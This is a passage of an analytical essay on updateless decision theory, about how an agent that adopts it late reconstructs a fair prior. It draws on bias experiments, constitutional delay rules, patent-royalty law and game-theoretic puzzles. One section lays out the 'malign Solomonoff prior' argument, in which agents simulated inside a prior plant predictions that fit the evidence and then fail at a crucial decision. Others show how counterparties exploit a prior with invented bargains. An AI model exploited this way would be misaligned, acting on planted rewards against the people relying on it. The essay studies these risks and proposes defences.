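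The participants behind this veil didn't know their positions, whereas a late adopter can only imagine not knowing. Huang, Greene and Bazerman studied this kind of imagining in 2019 by asking people what they would want if they could turn out to be anyone affected by a dilemma. This made people more likely to favour the greater good when they later judged the same dilemma in the ordinary way. But most of the dilemmas were about other people, so the participants had no position of their own to set aside.

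Spamann's study is closer to the late adopter's situation. Before making their predictions, some students read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The two sides' predictions still differed by 26 percentage points among these students, compared with 31 among similar students who got no reminder. That 5-point difference could easily be due to chance, although the study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

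### Laws that imitate a veil

Lawmakers know their own positions too, and some constitutions limit how they can use that knowledge. In 2001 the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule called such provisions in the US Constitution veil of ignorance rules. Some delay a law's effect. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, for instance, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise can't be sure of receiving it. Others require laws to be general. The Constitution forbids Congress to pass laws that punish particular people without a trial, so Congress has to write criminal laws that could apply to anyone, including its own members and their friends.

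Unlike the veil in Harsanyi's thought experiment, a delay creates real uncertainty. Suppose the two neighbours vote today on whether the strong one must share equally on a single day some years from now, and each year there is a 5% chance that they swap places. With the utilities from the table about food, a selfish neighbour benefits from the rule if its chance of being strong on that day is below 0.707. For the neighbour who is strong now, the chance after t years is

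0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^t,

which falls below 0.707 after nine years. It would then vote for sharing using only its present beliefs, with no reconstructed prior.

If the chance of swapping positions is only 1% a year, the delay has to be 44 years. Delay therefore works badly when people keep their positions for a long time, as they often do in politics. Most members of Congress who stand for re-election win, and only about a third of senators face an election before a pay rise takes effect.

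General wording also has limits, because a law can describe one person without naming them. The strong neighbour could propose that households with stone barns may keep their food, knowing that it has the only stone barn. A rule that hides from decision-makers how a decision will affect them can also hide useful information, since they may know most about their own problems.

None of this helps a late adopter decide what to do with food it already has, because a nine-year delay gives the strong neighbour a reason to share in nine years but not today.

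### Choosing what to forget

Suppose the strong neighbour gets 0.45 from its diary, 0.5 from a delegate and 0.473 from averaging. It keeps everything only if it uses the delegate's figure. To choose among the three procedures without favouring itself, it needs another procedure, which it must also choose impartially.

Nesov describes setting knowledge aside as choosing to follow a different agent that knows less. In the purest version of updateless decision theory, that agent knows as little as possible. But an agent that knows too little can't work out a policy, so in practice someone has to decide how much it knows. A late adopter makes this decision using everything it knows now, including its own position.

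Nesov suggests choosing the more ignorant agent for the kind of agent it is, without looking at the policy it would recommend. This could work if the policy is hard to predict. But the strong neighbour can easily predict that an agent who counts only two households will let the neighbour keep its food.

Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Demski, explains why learning everything and then deciding which information to use doesn't work in general. If the agent's way of selecting information depends on everything it has learned, its position can already affect what it does. Otherwise, the agent is just being updateless, and it may have committed itself to ignoring something it needed. A late adopter can't easily take the second course, because it already knows its position.

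One response to Soto is to have the agent set aside all its observations and keep the results of its calculations. This rule doesn't mention anyone's position and would be the same for both neighbours. But a neighbour that sets aside every observation no longer knows that there are two households or that food is scarce, so it has nothing to calculate k from.

The regress can stop at a choice that someone else made without knowing the agent's position. An AI's builders might have fixed its prior before deploying it, or a village might have a custom about sharing that is older than either neighbour. The strong neighbour can't change what the custom requires, but can still decide whether to follow it. If the village has two such customs, the neighbour again has to choose between procedures.

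### Whether a partial remedy is worth having

Because of the regress, a late adopter can't guarantee that its position had no influence, but some procedures allow much less influence than others. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's 1997 experiment indicates how much a simple procedure can help. They used the same Texas case with 98 business students, who all knew their side from the start. Half had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing the judge's award.

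| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |

But telling people about the bias had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. People expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Spamann mentions another method that has worked. Schweizer asked people to estimate each part of a probability calculation separately, then showed them the result. The strong neighbour could similarly estimate how many households there are, how many are strong and how often strength passes from parent to child before working out k.

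Whether such a remedy is enough depends on how close the agent is to the threshold. In the earlier example, hindsight bias raised the strong neighbour's k from 0.40 to 0.49, so the neighbour kept everything. Listing weaknesses reduced the gap in the Texas case by about 79%. If it reduced hindsight bias by the same proportion, the neighbour would set k at about 0.42 and share. But if the unbiased value were 0.46, the remaining bias of about 0.02 would still make the neighbour keep everything. Nobody has tested whether the method works as well on reconstructed priors as on guesses about a judge.

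These methods are for people who are trying to be fair, as many biased people may be. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* reports that participants gave much the same biased assessments in private as in public, which suggests that they believed them. But a neighbour determined to keep its food can list every weakness in its case and still set k at 0.5. To prevent that, someone else would have to choose the procedure, but the obvious candidate is the weak neighbour, which would benefit from a low k.

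## How counterparties can exploit a reconstructed prior

The weak neighbour can benefit from the strong one's procedure without having chosen it. If the strong neighbour is sincerely trying to work out a fair k, the weak one can try to persuade it to choose a lower number. A late adopter is still deciding how much weight to give histories it has ruled out, so anyone who can influence that decision can influence its actions. An ordinary agent is hard to manipulate in this way because it gives those histories no weight.

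### Invented bargains

Suppose a stranger asks the agent for $100. The stranger says they tossed a coin last year and would have given the agent $10,000 if it had landed heads, provided they expected the agent to pay on tails. This is Omega's offer without Nesov's stipulation that Omega is honest, so the stranger may have made up the coin toss.

For any promised reward, some prior weight w on heads is high enough to justify the demand. If the stranger offers $10,000, as in the original puzzle, they only have to persuade the agent that w is above 1/101. The agent has to consider their argument unless it has a fixed rule for setting w.

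Even a fixed w doesn't protect the agent if the stranger can raise the promised amount. When w is one in a million, a promise of $100 million is enough to justify a demand for $100. The stranger never has to pay the larger amount, because the promise is about a history that didn't happen.

A second stranger can use the same trick by telling the agent that, in another history, they would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would refuse the first stranger. Suppose the agent gives each of these histories a weight of 0.02.

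| History | Weight | Pay the first stranger | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 0.96 | −$100 | $0 |
| First stranger would have paid | 0.02 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Second stranger would have paid | 0.02 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Expected value | | +$104 | +$200 |

Before the second stranger arrived, paying was worth $102 and refusing was worth nothing. Now the two promises cancel out, and refusing is ahead by $96, which is 0.96 times the $100 the agent would really lose. But the first stranger can raise their promise to $20,000, which makes paying worth $304, and the second can then offer $30,000. Neither stranger will ever have to pay, so the agent's choice depends on which of them made the last offer.

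A track record would help to distinguish Omega from the strangers. People often add one to these puzzles, such as a long, documented history of correct predictions. Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that such details can seem irrelevant, but treats them as more significant. If a stranger has made the same offer to a thousand people and paid out on about half of the tosses, the agent has good evidence that heads was a real possibility. If every toss has landed tails, the offer is probably a fraud.

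The counterparty has more room to invent when the bargain is about mathematics. In the digit-of-pi version, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that Omega has no clean way to do this, because the many ways of calculating a digit are connected to the rest of mathematics. Omega therefore has to choose which of the agent's calculations to alter. Suppose one agent calculates the digit by an obscure method that Omega overlooks. In Omega's simulation, this agent still gets the real digit, concludes that agreeing to pay will cost it almost nothing, and agrees. Another agent uses a method that Omega does alter, gets the false digit, and refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent, although the two differ only in how they do arithmetic. On this view, Omega is in effect tampering with the agent's prior.

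The same post suggests that an agent should learn everything the counterparty holds fixed before choosing a policy. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid on 0. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. The agent can do better if it can first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. If it agrees to pay only when the second bit is 1, its policy is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or 62.5 cents.

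Looking at the second bit helps only if Omega keeps that bit at its actual value when it imagines the hidden bit coming out differently. If Omega changes both, the agent may do better to choose before looking. So which facts belong in the prior depends on what the counterparty varies. A counterparty that invents the bargain afterwards can claim to have varied whatever makes paying look best.

### Revealing new possibilities

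A counterparty can also manipulate an agent without lying to it. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose revising a prior to account for possibilities it missed. They apply this idea to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve.

Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. He moves first, can predict her perfectly, and dares only if he expects her to swerve in response. Alice therefore does best with a policy of always daring, because he will predict it and swerve.

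Some predictors, however, may dare no matter what. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call them crazy. If p is the prior probability of meeting one, the policy of always daring is worth −10p, since Alice crashes only into crazy predictors. The policy of swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, since every predictor will then dare. The swerving policy is better when p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, who always dare. She plans to dare, but an ordinary predictor dares first. This makes her realise that crazy predictors might exist, and she asks what prior probability she should have given them. If her answer is 0.2, daring is worth −2 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. The predictor dared because he foresaw this. If she had been certain to keep daring, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

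Alice could protect herself by daring whatever she learns. But she would then crash into every crazy predictor, and by her revised prior that policy is worse by 1. No policy in this game is both optimal by her revised prior and immune to this kind of manipulation. Macé, Clifton and Kollin conclude that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always achieve both. They also consider an agent that ignores a new possibility only when considering it would leave the agent open to exploitation, but that agent still crashes in this game.

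They prefer the policy that is optimal by the revised prior. If Alice accepts that p should have been 0.2, she already counts the cases in which ordinary predictors exploit her, and she still judges that daring is the worse policy. She cares about avoiding exploitation only insofar as it affects how well she does.

In the comments on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, one reader worries that agents will race to act crazy so that others add craziness to their priors, and asks how this differs from ordinary vulnerability to threats. The reply is that others gain only by making an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know, and that a fully aware Alice would have swerved too.

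This reply is convincing only if Alice gives the new possibility the right weight. If only 3% of predictors are crazy, daring is worth −0.3, so she should keep daring, and a predictor who expected that would swerve. To make her swerve, he has to push p above 10%, and one alarming demonstration might be enough. Macé, Clifton and Kollin mention, as an unrealistic example, an agent that divides its prior equally between the kinds of predictor it knows of. That agent would set p at 1/2, and anyone could exploit it by showing it something new.

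A counterparty can also choose which truths to reveal. The weak neighbour might tell the strong one about three families who lost everything in a flood, but not about the thirty whose land stayed dry. The strong neighbour then ends up with a k that is too low, even though everything the weak one said was true.

### Reasoners inside a simplicity prior

Even a prior taken from a formula, which seems to leave no opportunity for persuasion, might let other agents influence whoever uses it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued this about the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Mark Xu sets out a version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

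Some short programs generate whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules can produce very complex patterns. If a universe like this runs for long enough, agents with goals may appear and take control of much of it. To produce a prediction, the program also has to read a string of bits from somewhere in its universe. The agents could work out which places are easy to specify and write whatever they like there. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* retells the argument as a story in which our civilisation spreads through the universe and discovers that its physics is extremely simple in one computational model.

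These inhabitants might want to influence beings in other universes who use the prior to make important decisions. They could write a string that matches everything those beings have observed so far, then becomes false at a crucial moment. Until that moment, no evidence would count against their program.

Whether this works depends on how long the programs are. Suppose an honest program takes 150 bits to specify the agent's universe and 150 to locate the agent's data, for a total of 300. The inhabitants' program might need 150 bits for their universe and 100 for the place where they write. If they divide their efforts equally among a million targets, each target gets a millionth of the weight, which adds about 20 bits. Their total is then 270 bits, 30 fewer than the honest program's, so their program has about a billion times the weight. They can save bits because they aim only at important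 decisions, while the honest program has to pick out one stream of data from all those in its world. But these numbers are invented, and if the place where they write took 60 more bits to specify, the honest program would have about a billion times the weight of theirs.

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* objects that the inhabitants of a program can't use the Solomonoff prior exactly, or simulate anyone who does, because it is uncomputable. It is therefore unclear how they could search for universes where people use it. One reply in the comments is that understanding a prior well enough to influence it may take much less computing power than using it. Real agents would also use approximations, which are easier to simulate. But an approximation with a strict limit on running time would exclude programs that have to simulate billions of years of history before they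 print anything.

Another objection is that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe a program will read, so their guesses would be no better than chance. But they can at least spread their messages at random, and they would do something else only if they expected it to work better. Any data worth predicting may also have a simple explanation that doesn't involve agents, in which case a direct program would be shorter than theirs. Nobody has calculated the program lengths that would settle this.

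An updateless agent seems more exposed than an ordinary one in at least one respect. Suppose the honest program has eight times the weight of the inhabitants' program, and both fit the data so far. An ordinary agent gives the inhabitants' program a probability of 1/9 and may make one bad decision as a result, but once the program's prediction fails, the agent drops it. An updateless agent keeps giving the program a weight of 1/9 when it compares policies. The inhabitants could then reward it in the history they control for what it would do in the history where their prediction fails. If they offer 20 units for each act that loses the agent 1 unit, the act is worth 20/9 − 8/9, or about 1.3 units, so the agent keeps performing it long after seeing the prediction fail.

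Demski considers a related complication in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The imaginary lizards who reward updating might reward it in many worlds, so describing them needn't include any bits to pick out Earth. If there is a limit to how much the agent can value any outcome, spreading the reward across many worlds makes behaviour on Earth matter less. But the lizards could avoid that by rewarding only agents that behave as they wish in every world.

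An updateless agent has the advantage that it can adopt a policy of ignoring such rewards, which leaves reasoners who foresee this with no motive to offer them. Another commenter adds that beings with vastly more computing power than the agent gain little by trying to influence it, because it can't work out what they want. Neither point helps against lizards who value updating for its own sake, since they would offer their rewards whatever the agent's policy.

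### Negotiating over a past agreement

Someone who infringes a US patent owes its owner at least a reasonable royalty. To set the amount, courts often reconstruct the licence negotiation that the two sides would have had just before the infringement began, supposing that both were willing to reach a deal and assumed the patent was valid and infringed. In *Georgia-Pacific v. United States Plywood* (1970), a federal court listed fifteen factors to consider, and lawyers still argue from that list.

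Each side has a reason to describe the earlier expectations in its own favour. Suppose an infringer forecast sales of $2 million and actually sold $40 million. If the two sides would have agreed on a single payment of 5% of expected sales, the payment would be $100,000 based on the forecast and $2 million based on actual sales. The owner will argue that everyone could see the product would sell well, and the infringer will point to the forecast. If the product had sold poorly, they would have swapped arguments, so both would fail the swap test.

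Courts have disagreed about whether later facts should count. In *Sinclair Refining v. Jenkins Petroleum* (1933), a dispute over a contract to hand over a patent application, the Supreme Court called later experience a "book of wisdom" that courts may not neglect. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, likewise allowed courts to consider events that the imagined negotiators couldn't have foreseen in *Fromson v. Western Litho Plate* (1988). But in *Interactive Pictures v. Infinite Pictures* (2001), it upheld a royalty based on the infringer's own earlier forecast, even though sales had fallen short. In *Riles v. Shell* (2002), it said that a royalty must relate to the time of the infringement, not be an after-the-fact assessment.

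*Aqua Shield v. Inter Pool Cover Team* (2014) allows a court to use the infringer's actual profits as evidence of what the two sides would have expected, but not simply to substitute them for that expectation. A late adopter could treat its own strength in the same way, as limited evidence of how predictable its rise was. Its weaker neighbour would then argue that the rise was pure luck, and the late adopter might argue that it was inevitable. A patent court has business plans, comparable licences and a judge who gains nothing from the answer. The neighbours may have none of these, and the late adopter would be judging its own case.

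### Defences and their costs

An agent could publish its rule before anyone makes it an offer. For example, it could give any bargain without a public record a weight of 1/1,000 and treat every promise above $10,000 as if it were $10,000. It would then pay no more than about $10 for any one invented bargain. Publishing the rule also helps honest counterparties predict the agent, which they must do to reward it. But dishonest counterparties who have read the rule will each ask for exactly $10, and a hundred of them would cost the agent $1,000, so it needs a limit on its total payments too. The rule will also make the agent turn down a genuine bargain that costs $500 and has no public record.

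Fixing weights in advance has a similar drawback in Chicken. If Alice announces that she will never give a newly revealed kind of predictor more than 5% weight, ordinary predictors have no reason to dare. But if 30% of predictors are actually crazy, her policy of daring is worth −3, compared with −1 for swerving.

A simpler defence is to ignore any bargain proposed by someone who would gain from it. This works against the stranger at the door, but it also makes the agent refuse Omega in the original mugging, because Omega gains $100 on tails. A stranger can also evade the rule by sending a friend who seems to have no stake. The agent would have to apply the rule to itself too, since it gains $100 whenever it thinks of a being like No-mega that makes refusing seem wise.

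The agent could instead assume symmetry: every unsupported bargain comes with an equal and opposite one. In the case of the two strangers, this left only the real cost of paying, so the agent refused. The agent doesn't need to estimate w, and a larger promise doesn't help the stranger because the opposite promise grows with it. But the agent then acts like an ordinary updating agent wherever it has no evidence to break the symmetry, which may include most of the neighbours' case. The weak neighbour could offer some evidence about r, the chance that it would have shared if it had been strong. It might show, for instance, that it gave away half its harvest in the one year when it had more, though that wouldn't help the strong neighbour find k.

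Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a condition called Eventual Learning, which would limit the damage over time. An agent may be updateless about a fact for a while but must eventually act as if it had updated on it. If the delay is one year, an agent facing Omega's weekly requests stops after paying $5,200. However, an Omega that predicts this will also stop paying after a year if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, the agent would therefore prefer to commit itself to paying for longer, which gives it a reason to rewrite its own rule. Demski doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. Demski also suggests giving less influence to "greedy" hypotheses, which impose too many requirements on what the agent does in other histories, but how to justify this remains an open problem.

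For demands from strangers, the best of these defences seems to be symmetry combined with a request for a track record. Anyone can invent a bargain, but someone who really makes such offers will usually have paid somebody before. This defence helps least with a single bargain between two people who have never swapped roles, such as the neighbours.

### Different priors without manipulation

Agents can do badly even when everyone is honest. Soto points out that updateless agents with different priors may settle on incompatible policies, and that each then has reason to stick to its own.

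Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units of food. Each commits to a demand, and if the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. The first agent's prior gives a 95% chance that the second will accept 30 units and a 100% chance that it will accept 50. Demanding 70 therefore gives the first agent an expected 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 units, which is better than a sure 50. The second agent's prior gives a 95% chance that the first will accept 50 and a 100% chance that it will accept 70. Demanding 50 therefore gives the second agent an expected 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 units, which is better than a sure 30. Their demands add up to 120, so both get nothing, even though neither has lied or tried to change what the other believes.

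An agent that looked at the other's demand first could lower its own and avoid this. But a counterparty who expects it to back down can demand 99 units and leave it with one. Soto sees this as a basic trade-off. The more an agent's choice depends on what it learns about others, the better it can respond to them, but the more easily they can exploit it. The right balance depends on the agent's prior, so agents with different priors may choose different balances.

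Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. It makes tasks of fixed difficulty easier, such as beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't get easier as both players improve. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

The neighbours could try to avoid a clash by agreeing on k before either makes a demand. But with r at 0.9, both know the strong one keeps its food if k is 0.5 and shares it if k is 0.4, so they would dispute k just as they would have disputed the food.
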